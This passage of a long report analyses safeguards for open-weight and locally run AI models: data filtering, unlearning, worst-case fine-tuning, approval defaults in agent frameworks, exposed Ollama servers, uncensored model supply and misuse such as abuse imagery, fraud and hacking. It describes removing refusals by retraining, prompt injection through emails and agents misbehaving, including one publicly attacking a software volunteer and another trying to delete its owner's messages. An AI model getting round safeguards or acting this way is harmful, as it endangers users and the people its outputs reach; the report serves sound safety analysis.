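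O'Brien and colleagues are careful not to overstate this result. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think an attacker may have more trouble obtaining good training material, since other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the documents and questions used in the experiment. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble, and nobody has yet measured how much of it an attacker would need.

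A simpler way to defeat the safeguard is to give the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. A personal agent with a search tool can fetch such papers itself. But O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may not add much. Casper and colleagues call this an open question. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online, and models that know a field may have the same advantage over models that don't, but researchers had not tested this directly in large models.

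Filtering also works much better against some harms than others. It works for knowledge found in a small, recognisable set of documents, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It doesn't work well for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or agreeing to harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data. Hacking falls in between, because attack and defence use largely the same skills. Filtering can do little about fraud, which mostly takes ordinary writing.

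It is also unclear whether filtering works on much larger models such as Amazon Ergo, which is roughly 160 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but recommended testing it on models with more than 7 billion weights. It also warns that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies.

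### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach starts with an ordinary model and trains it so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability fail. Much of this work is called "unlearning". It appeals to developers because they can apply it to a finished model without paying to train a new one.

Methods for making models resist harmful training have had disappointing results. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these kinds of model, the best protection lasts only several hundred training steps. Developers often report that their own models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples undid the protection.

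Stronger edits to remove a capability tend to damage the rest of the model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested especially deep edits on small models. The edited models became worse at producing the unwanted answers, but a different way of questioning them still found every correct answer. Every version of the edits also damaged the models' other behaviour beyond the limit the researchers had set.

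Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, it stopped models from answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, which data filtering failed to do. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents containing the answers.

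Casper and colleagues conclude that practical methods can at best make harmful alteration sufficiently onerous. That would deter most people if every user had to do the work alone, but one skilled person can do it once and publish the result. The protection therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share, and even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

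### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume the safeguards will fail and find out in advance what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this before the company released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model but had technical experts, specialised data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time.

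The researchers first trained a nearly finished version of the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities remained intact. This is a cleaner comparison than Sokhansanj's because it tests the same model before and after training. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had placed below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches High in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. The two did about equally well on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well as the released gpt-oss, or nearly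 as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI therefore released a model whose refusals it knew people could remove, partly because it judged that even the worst version would not be capable enough to cross its threshold. This is a more honest basis for a release than a low compliance rate, which describes only the version that cautious users will run. The comparison with other open models was also fairly conservative, because OpenAI had not retrained the rival models in the same way. Their worst versions would probably have scored higher, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger.

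A test protects people only if it persuades the developer to delay a release, change the model or keep it closed. Once the model is released, it is too late to act on what anyone learns. The test also covers only the dangers that the developer chooses to examine. OpenAI tested for biology and hacking, so its result doesn't cover scams, harassment or encouraging a person in crisis to harm themselves, and the version without refusals might be capable enough for those. A result can also go out of date, because somebody may later find a better way to retrain the model or connect it to better tools, so the worst version that testers could produce in 2025 is only a minimum estimate of how dangerous the model could become.

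The same experiment is a reason for caution about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several other biology collections. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model without the same reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it. Halving the text on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it, which could explain why *Deep Ignorance* found such a strong effect and OpenAI did not.

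### How widely developers use these methods

Few developers have reported using any of these protections. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, one from each organisation. Six of the developers mentioned selecting training data for safety to some extent, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training a model to resist alteration, and only gpt-oss came with a test of altered versions. Developers may use protections they don't report, but outsiders can't check them.

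Commercial incentives are probably part of the reason. A developer that filters its data pays for the work and risks making its model less useful, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Bengio and colleagues called the technical protections for open-weight models "immature" in November 2025. Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that major developers had begun to adopt some of them, but still listed their real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence.

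Z.ai's document for GLM-4.5 was among those that mentioned none of these methods, but there are signs of change. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI argued in a joint framework that open-weight developers should act on warning signs at lower levels of capability than closed developers, because they can do so little about a model after releasing it. Tse and colleagues present this as guidance that does not bind any developer.

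### Which kind of safety each safeguard can protect

| Safeguard | Resistance to misuse | Prevention of accidents | Protection of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and logs on the user's machine | Only while the owner wants them | Useful if they cover the agent's actions | Useful if the user leaves them on |
| Standing instructions | Weak | Some help, but the model may not follow them | Good in tests on messages about suicide |
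| Trained refusals | Until someone alters the weights | Little | Mixed, since some refusals fail people in distress |
| Filtered training data | Good for rare, specialised knowledge | None | Little |
| Training against alteration | A delay at best | Little | Possible, if it survives ordinary fine-tuning |
| Worst-case testing | Informs the decision to release | None as OpenAI used it | None as OpenAI used it |

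Filtering the training data is the only safeguard that offers much resistance to an owner determined to misuse the model, and it covers a narrow range of harms. Those harms include some of the worst, such as a biological attack, so filtering may still be well worth doing. It gives almost no protection to the targets of fraud, who have to rely on mail providers, banks and their own suspicion.

Filters, logs and limits on what the agent can access are much more useful against accidents than leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model or training it to refuse requests. An honest owner has good reason to keep these safeguards.

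Protecting users is harder, because a vulnerable person needs a model with good judgment. Removing every mention of a harmful subject from the training data might even make its judgment worse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data without toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model trained without any text about suicide might likewise fail to recognise the warning signs.

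Training models to resist alteration could be more valuable for protecting these users than for stopping criminals. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a diary or work emails isn't trying to remove its safeguards, so even modest resistance might preserve them. Current methods may not provide even that, since *Deep Ignorance* found that fine-tuning models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly eroded the protection from circuit breaking.

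## Why default settings matter even when users can change them

On a home computer, filters, logs and approval steps work only while the owner leaves them on, so the software's initial settings matter a lot. A default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it, while a lock is a setting the user can't change. A warning describes a risk to the user without changing the setting.

The agent framework OpenClaw has defaults, warnings and something close to a lock. On an ordinary computer, it accepts connections only from that computer by default, but the owner can change this. If the owner opens it to other machines without setting up a login, it won't start, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. This is close to a lock, but the program is open source, so a determined owner could rewrite it. Its audit command warns about passwords of fewer than 24 characters, but the owner can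 ignore the warning. True locks are rare on hardware the user controls. Most are elsewhere, such as a mail provider's limit on bulk messages.

### How strongly people keep defaults

The best evidence that defaults matter comes from outside computing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of the people hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, although both groups were free to join or leave. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the contribution rate the company had chosen.

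*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who end up with an option from 50% to 77%. The effect varied a lot between studies and tended to be larger when people took the default as a recommendation.

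That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of studies, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The studies covered many kinds of nudge, including reminders and information labels, and the results varied so much that some kinds may still work well. The pension study is a reason to think defaults are among them.

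None of this research measured AI assistants. People who install a language model at home probably know more about computers than the average employee, and many chose local software because they wanted control, so they may change more settings. But an agent framework has dozens of settings, and even a confident user may not change those whose effects are hard to predict.

### The settings that decide the risk

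Much of the risk in a personal deployment depends on a few defaults: which model the software offers first, what standing instructions the model gets, whether other machines can connect, whether actions need approval, which files and accounts the agent can reach, and whether the software keeps logs.

The first model a user runs determines which trained refusals they start with. Ollama's *Docker* guide uses Meta's Llama 3.2 as its example, so a reader who copies the command gets Meta's safety training without having to think about it. The choice could have been much worse, since some models, such as Mistral 7B, refused very little when researchers tested them unaltered.

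Users inherit standing instructions just as easily. The clinicians' guidance on replying to people in distress would reach many more users if it came with the software than if users had to find it and paste it in. Edits to these instructions also matter. An agent that publicly attacked a volunteer on the matplotlib software project was running with an edited personality file.

Ollama doesn't receive the prompts that people type into local models, so if the owner's computer keeps no record, nobody has one. OpenClaw keeps transcripts, which can help an owner find out how a confidential message reached the wrong person. But Jin and colleagues warn that transcripts can also hold sensitive information long after a conversation ends.

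### Whether strangers can reach an Ollama server

Whether Ollama accepts outside connections by default depends on how the owner installed it, and sources disagree about the default. Ollama's documentation and the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, state that it accepts connections only from the same computer unless the owner changes a setting. But SecurityWeek, reporting on research by the security company Cyera, states that Ollama listens on every network connection the computer has.

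Ollama's ordinary app for Mac, Windows or Linux is closed to other machines by default, but running it in a container is an exception. A container is a package that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer, and other machines can reach the program only through a numbered port that the owner publishes. The command in Ollama's guide publishes the port without naming an address, and Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that Docker then opens it on all of the computer's addresses. Docker calls this behaviour "insecure by default". Someone who follows the official instructions can therefore end up with an open server without changing any setting.

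Whether the whole internet can reach that server depends on the network. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, but a rented server with a public address may have nothing blocking them. A firewall on the machine may not help either, because traffic to a published container port can bypass its usual rules, according to OpenClaw's advice on containers. LM Studio makes the choice more explicit by requiring users to turn on an option before other devices can connect, as described in *Serve on Local Network*.

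The default matters especially for Ollama because its server doesn't require a login. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a server copy parts of its memory with three requests. According to NVD, the copied data could include access keys for other services, standing instructions and other people's conversations. An installation with default settings had the same flaw, but strangers on the internet couldn't connect to it.

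Defaults also affect how users get updates. Ollama downloads them automatically on Mac and Windows, and the user only has to restart the program. On Linux, the user has to run the installer again. Public servers often run Linux, so the owners who most needed the fix may have been among those who had to install it manually.

### What OpenClaw does without asking

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the framework's defaults as conservative, which is fair for incoming messages. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent responds only in groups its owner has approved. But the defaults are much looser about what the agent may do once it has accepted a request. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can run commands on the owner's computer without asking. OpenClaw blocks commands by default only in a sandbox, an environment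 that separates the agent from the rest of the machine. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across chat services.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Its reasoning is that the software has a single trusted owner, who shouldn't have to confirm their own orders. It attributes most failures to cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", so its first priority is controlling who can talk to the agent.

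This reasoning works for strangers who message the agent directly, but not for prompt injection. If an owner asks the agent to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions, the request passes every identity check because it came from the owner. According to the page, people can manipulate the model, and owners should limit the damage it could do. One way is an approval prompt, which gives the owner a chance to notice that a request for a summary has led to a command that uploads files.

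OpenClaw's default seems to have been stricter at first. Early design notes called for OpenClaw to ask the owner about any command that wasn't on an approved list. A later version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running without approval as "now the default host behavior". Kilo's *Exec approvals*, the documentation for a product built on OpenClaw, describes a default that blocks every command until the owner lists the permitted ones. Two people can therefore run much the same software and start with opposite defaults.

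OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced a compromise called auto mode ("YOLO" is the project's name for running without approvals). Commands on the approved list run immediately. For any other command, the software sends a second model a short description that includes the command and the folder it would run in. That model can approve a single low-risk use or pass the decision to the owner. An owner can keep the agent's main model local and use a stronger hosted model as the reviewer, but the hosting company then sees the commands under review. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends auto mode for coding agents, but the project wrote, "We are not changing the default today," so the owner has to turn it on.

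OpenClaw also publishes a much stricter configuration that owners can copy, which blocks commands and turns off the file tools. If people keep the default settings as they do with pension plans, few will use it. Even turning on command approvals gives an owner only partial protection, because approvals cover commands run on the computer but not messages sent through a chat service. OpenClaw's security goals include a wider rule that the agent must get explicit approval for sensitive actions.

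### A scan of exposed servers

SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, spent 293 days looking for Ollama servers that outsiders could reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 in 130 countries. About 48% advertised that they could call tools, and at least 201 had standing instructions that removed the model's guardrails.

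Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Cyera later put the number of exposed servers at about 300,000, but the two groups may have counted differently, so this doesn't show that the number has grown.

The study gives only a rough idea of how many servers were in people's homes. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, the same share as on the largest cloud companies' networks. The researchers couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. Fixed-line networks also serve offices. Home connections often change IP address, so one household may be counted several times.

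The scan also missed every installation closed to outsiders. Without a count of those, nobody can calculate what share of owners open their servers. The study does not separate owners who changed the setting themselves from those who copied a container command that opened the port for them.

SentinelLABS says the servers that advertised tool calling could execute code and interact with other systems, and considers this the most severe risk it found. But advertising tool calling shows only that the model can output a tool call. Another program, such as an agent framework, has to execute the call, and the advertisement doesn't show whether one was connected. The 48% figure is therefore better read as the share of servers that could support an agent, whether or not they did.

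The 201 servers with instructions to remove guardrails are about 0.1% of the total. This is a minimum, because the researchers could read only the instructions that servers exposed. It is also a poor measure of how many people run modified models, which need no such instructions. SentinelLABS found that the instructions to remove guardrails followed standard templates, which suggests that server owners were copying them from one another.

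One finding in the study hints that people who run local models keep the defaults. Nearly half of the servers used the same 4-bit compression format, which Ollama's library usually supplies unless the user asks for another. SentinelLABS attributes the format's popularity to limited memory, which is surely part of the explanation. But the format was also the most common on the big cloud platforms, where an owner can rent a machine with more memory.

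People who carelessly leave a server exposed can also help someone else do harm. A stranger can use the server to write spam or phishing emails while its owner pays for the electricity and no provider monitors the requests. The Hacker News reports that the company Pillar Security uncovered a criminal operation that searched for exposed AI servers, tested the quality of their answers and sold access to them.

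### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 people install a personal agent, and one in 1,000 has a serious accident if the agent acts without approval. If the software has no approval step, there will be 100 accidents. Now suppose the agent asks for approval by default, asking prevents every accident, and 90% of owners keep the default. The other 10,000 switch it off and have 10 accidents, so the default has prevented 90.

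Suppose also that 50 of the owners intend harm. They can switch off the approval step or approve each harmful action, so the default stops none of them.

The value of the default therefore depends on how much of the total harm comes from accidents. If each malicious owner does as much damage as one accident, the default reduces the total from the equivalent of 150 accidents to 60. If each does as much damage as 100 accidents, the total falls from 5,100 to 5,010, a drop of less than 2%.

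The result also depends on how well the approval step works and how many owners keep it:

| Approval step (all figures invented) | Owners who keep it | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Prevents every accident | 90% | 10 |
| Prevents half, because owners approve without reading | 90% | 55 |
| Prevents every accident, but interrupts constantly | 60% | 40 |
| Prevents 80%, and interrupts only for risky actions | 90% | 28 |

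All these figures hold only if the owners who switch the step off are no more accident-prone than the rest. But they may be the ones who give their agents the most to do. If that 10% of owners would have had half the accidents, even a perfect approval step would leave 50 of them.

A closed network port can prevent slightly more misuse than an approval step can. Neither restrains the 50 malicious owners on their own machines, but a closed port stops them, and criminals who never installed the software, from using other people's machines.

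### Whether removable safeguards are pointless

A default safeguard can protect owners from dangers they haven't thought about, even if they could remove it in a minute. It is probably wasted on the 50 owners in the example who intend harm, but the other 99,950 more often have problems because they overlooked a danger. The Meta employee whose agent tried to delete all her messages did not want them deleted.

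A default that takes some effort to change might also deter casual misuse. A person who wants to send a cruel message to a former partner may give up if the assistant refuses, whereas someone who makes a living from fraud will look for another model. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up, so it would be unwise to assume that many do.

A more serious weakness is that the original supplier doesn't set the defaults for everyone. Someone who repackages the software or writes a popular installation guide can change the starting point for thousands of people who never make the choice themselves. The copied instructions in the SentinelLABS study may have spread this way. Changing the defaults can also benefit the public, as with Kilo's stricter version of the approval settings. Suppliers' choices of defaults affect what happens whether or not they have a moral duty to choose safe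 ones.

### Whether strict defaults drive people to modified models

Strict defaults may also annoy users so much that they install a modified model, leaving them with less protection than a milder default would have. The complaints about "paternalistic" filters in Lee and colleagues' forum study make this plausible for refusals. Someone whose assistant keeps refusing harmless requests could switch to another ordinary model that refuses less often. But people tend to use whatever is easiest to install, and a modified model may take no more effort than an ordinary one. A user who installs the modified model loses far more protection than they wanted to.

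This is a reason to choose a default model that refuses accurately, rather than one that refuses as little as possible. Phi-4-mini, which often failed to engage with people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, would be a bad default for a home assistant because it would frustrate users without making them safer. It is unknown how many people such a model would drive away. There appears to be no published study that follows the same users before and after a default became stricter, which would be needed to find out.

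The worry makes less sense for approval prompts. These come from the agent framework, so replacing the model doesn't remove them, and an owner who is tired of them will simply turn them off. OpenClaw's post on auto mode describes the strict setting, which asks about every command that isn't on the approved list, as "noisy for busy agents". This suggests that the project saw the interruptions as a real drawback, though it doesn't show how many owners would have turned the prompts off.

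A milder approval step can therefore prevent more accidents than a strict one. In the invented example, a step that prevents 80% of accidents and is kept by 90% of owners leaves 28 accidents, while a perfect step kept by only 60% of owners leaves 40. Auto mode attempts this kind of compromise. Its success depends on how often the reviewing model recognises dangerous commands, including those written to deceive it. OpenClaw instructs the reviewer to treat the command's text as untrusted and to pass the decision to a human if the text contains instructions to the reviewer, but the model may not always follow this instruction.

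## Deliberate misuse and how much local models add to it

Misuse means deliberately using the assistant to harm someone else. Default settings hardly restrain a user who intends harm, and neither do trained refusals once someone has altered the weights. But many people who misuse a local model could have done the same thing with a hosted chatbot, a search engine or ordinary software. A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what those people could do by other means.

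### How to work out marginal risk

A simple formula captures the idea:

marginal risk = users with intent × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters want to send false bank notices. With templates and hosted chatbots, each has a 30% chance of cheating somebody out of $2,000. A local model raises that chance to 31%. On average, the fraudsters would take $600,000 in total without the local model and $620,000 with it, so the model adds $20,000. A newspaper could truthfully report $620,000 of fraud committed with local AI, which is 31 times the amount the model added.

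Suppose 1,000 people want to make a convincing sexual image of someone they know. Only 2% have the skill to do it with photo-editing software, but 90% can do it with an image model on their own computer. The model adds 880 victims, raising the total from 20 to 900.

The second result depends heavily on what "without the model" means. If websites that make such images would already let 70% of these people succeed, the local model adds only 200 victims. If the police then shut down the websites, the figure returns to 880, even though the model is the same. The marginal risk of local models therefore tends to rise as hosted services become stricter.

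The idea of marginal risk entered the debate over open-weight models mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show how much risk the model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. Applying the framework themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

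Critics of the framework object mostly to its baseline of what is already available, because each new release becomes part of it. Suppose five developers release models that each raise an attacker's chance of success by four percentage points over the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together the five models add 20 points. The same objection can be raised against OpenAI's decision to compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models before releasing it.

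The formula also treats the number of users with intent as fixed, though a model might increase it. A cheerful, compliant model might encourage someone towards violence who had no plan before, as Hunter fears, and an easy tool might tempt a teenager who would never have learned photo editing. Good figures for the formula are also rarely available, and without them the decision to release a model depends on whether developers have to prove that it is safe or critics have to prove that it is dangerous. The formula is still useful for showing which number an argument depends on.

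### How many modified models are in circulation

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs, contains the fullest count so far of such models. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific modifiers. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and discard about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies of them. The rest were blends of several models or collections of harmful training data.

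Sokhansanj's search had found 8,608 repositories about six months earlier, and the 10a Labs paper mentions another study that identified 11,000 modified models. The three counts are of the same order of magnitude, but they can't be compared to measure growth because they used different search terms and methods. All such figures are rough. 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and no person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. Its search also missed other hosting sites and anything shared privately.

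Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which an ordinary laptop can run, make up 41% of the total. In November 2025, a free program automated most of the work, and modifiers then went from publishing about 89 original models a month to about 338.

Deleting a modified model from Hugging Face does little to reduce the supply. On average, other people have repackaged each original 2.4 times, in different file formats, under different accounts and sometimes on a different site. The people who modify models and the people who repackage them are mostly separate groups, so a copy doesn't depend on the modifier's account. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, one large repackager's account disappeared from Hugging Face along with 936 compressed models, but other copies remained elsewhere. Repackaging is the most concentrated part of the supply, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies.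 Acting against those three would affect far more of the supply than acting against three modifiers, although others could take over the work.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to a modified model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications (25%) as "explicitly malicious", a group that covers programs for hacking, fraud or making malware, and programs whose content specifically exploits the lack of guardrails. The other 75% could serve honest or harmful purposes.

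That 25% needs careful interpretation because a tool for breaking into networks looks much the same whether its author tests security for a living or robs people, and a dramatic name may be a joke or an advertisement. Publishing a program is also different from using it to hurt someone. GitHub users can mark a program they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Most of these programs have probably had very few users, but even one serious criminal using one could do harm.

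The number of applications followed ease of installation more closely than it followed the number of models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the surge in modified models, and 10a Labs notes that it coincided with Ollama maturing as a way to distribute models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% tell users to download from Hugging Face directly. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of modified models, which programmers can add with a single command because it is listed in Ollama's library. Defaults seem to influence the developers of these applications as they do honest owners, and some users may have chosen a modified model only because it came with the application.

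### Sexual images of real people and children

The clearest documented harm involves sexual images. Most of them come from image generators rather than the language models that run assistants. But many image generators also have open weights and run on home computers, and a personal agent can use one as a tool.

*How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a single month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF also reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it. It later found 13 AI-generated videos of child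 sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

These figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked, and the IWF usually can't tell which program made an image. The evidence is still far better than for most kinds of misuse, because the image itself is the harm and people who trade images leave copies behind.

Police cases confirm that some people make AI-generated abuse images at home. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries. The operation had identified 273 suspects, all linked to a Danish man who made such images and distributed them online. In the United States, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 after investigators found more than 13,000 generated images on his laptop, many of them depicting children. According to the prosecutors, he had used a publicly available image model. They learned of him after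 he sent images to a boy on Instagram and the company reported his account.

The best evidence on images of adults concerns the supply of tools for making them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to produce images of identifiable people, 96% of which depicted women. The variants run on consumer hardware and had been downloaded almost 15 million times. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, and not every image is sexual, but the researchers found that many of the variants were intended for sexual images.

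Hosted services cause the same harm. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A company with lax limits can do more damage in a fortnight than a large number of hobbyists. But xAI restricted the feature that month after governments and the public objected, and nobody can impose such a restriction on copies of a model on private computers. For pictures of this kind, the marginal risk of local models is therefore large and likely to grow as hosted services tighten their limits, which supports the 2024 judgment of Kapoor and colleagues.

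### Fraud and harassment

Fraud was big business before people could run capable models at home. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. A local model can write scam messages, but how much that helps a fraudster depends on what else they could use.

Laboratory results suggest that language models write good phishing emails and that hosted models are enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received one written and personalised entirely by hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. Fewer clicks would lead to theft outside the experiment, because many frauds fail when banks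 or mail filters block them or the victim has second thoughts.

There is some documentation of criminals using both hosted and open-weight models. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious AI services offered on underground markets and elsewhere in 2023. Some sent their customers' requests to hosted models with wording meant to get round the safeguards, while others ran open-weight models with weakened constraints. The sellers seem to have treated the two as substitutes, which suggests that open-weight models added little risk at the time. The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the forum posts in NPR's report about scam calls.

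This may be changing as companies that host models get better at catching fraudsters, because someone who loses an account every week has a good reason to switch to a model that no one monitors. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to use privately run agents throughout their work, from breaking into networks to running scams. He points out that no single task limits most of this criminal economy, so the gain would come from doing many tasks faster. This is a forecast, but it shows a weakness in the formula. A fraudster who already succeeds sometimes may succeed ten times as often with an agent that works all night, and a single "chance of success" doesn't measure that increase. For fraud, it is better to compare the expected number of victims per fraudster with and without the model.

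Harassment works on a smaller scale, and one determined person can do great damage to one victim without much technology. In 2025 a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty to cyberstalking a university professor. Among other things, he had given her personal details and home address to chatbots that then posed as her and invited strangers to her house. He used hosted services. A local model would have let him do the same without leaving records on a company's servers, which might have made him harder to convict. In a case like this, the model would mainly improve the harasser's chance of escaping, which the formula counts only if he would otherwise have been stopped.

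### Cyberattack

The strongest laboratory evidence that open-weight models can help with a serious crime concerns hacking, and much of it comes from tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai had let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights for two weeks while the company strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access.

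Z.ai published scores for two separate skills. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm a flaw in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, as the journalists Baptista and Chen report. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The open model, GLM-5.3, was therefore about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is the skill defenders need most, but much worse at building attacks, which matters to defenders only when they want proof.

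Anthropic then ran its own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built working exploits (code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference between these success rates, about 12% and 14%, could be due to chance. In April Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of this ability, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model that was about as good on this test.

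Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker would face, but it partly reflects the difference between hosted and downloadable models. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training can be included in the downloaded weights, and users can undo it.

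Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that compete with Z.ai's, so both have a commercial interest in showing that downloadable rivals are dangerous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, repeats a claim from one anonymous source close to the Trump administration that leading American companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The commercial motive is clear even without that claim.

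Organisations that don't sell competing models have also found GLM-5.3 highly capable at cyber tasks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The security company Irregular tested the released model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

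Irregular also found that some test scores may overstate a model's ability to find new flaws. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, presumably because the altered lines stood out against the version the model remembered. That comparison does not help an attacker find a flaw that nobody knows about. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code in the same way, so the finding weakens claims about absolute ability more than it weakens comparisons between models.

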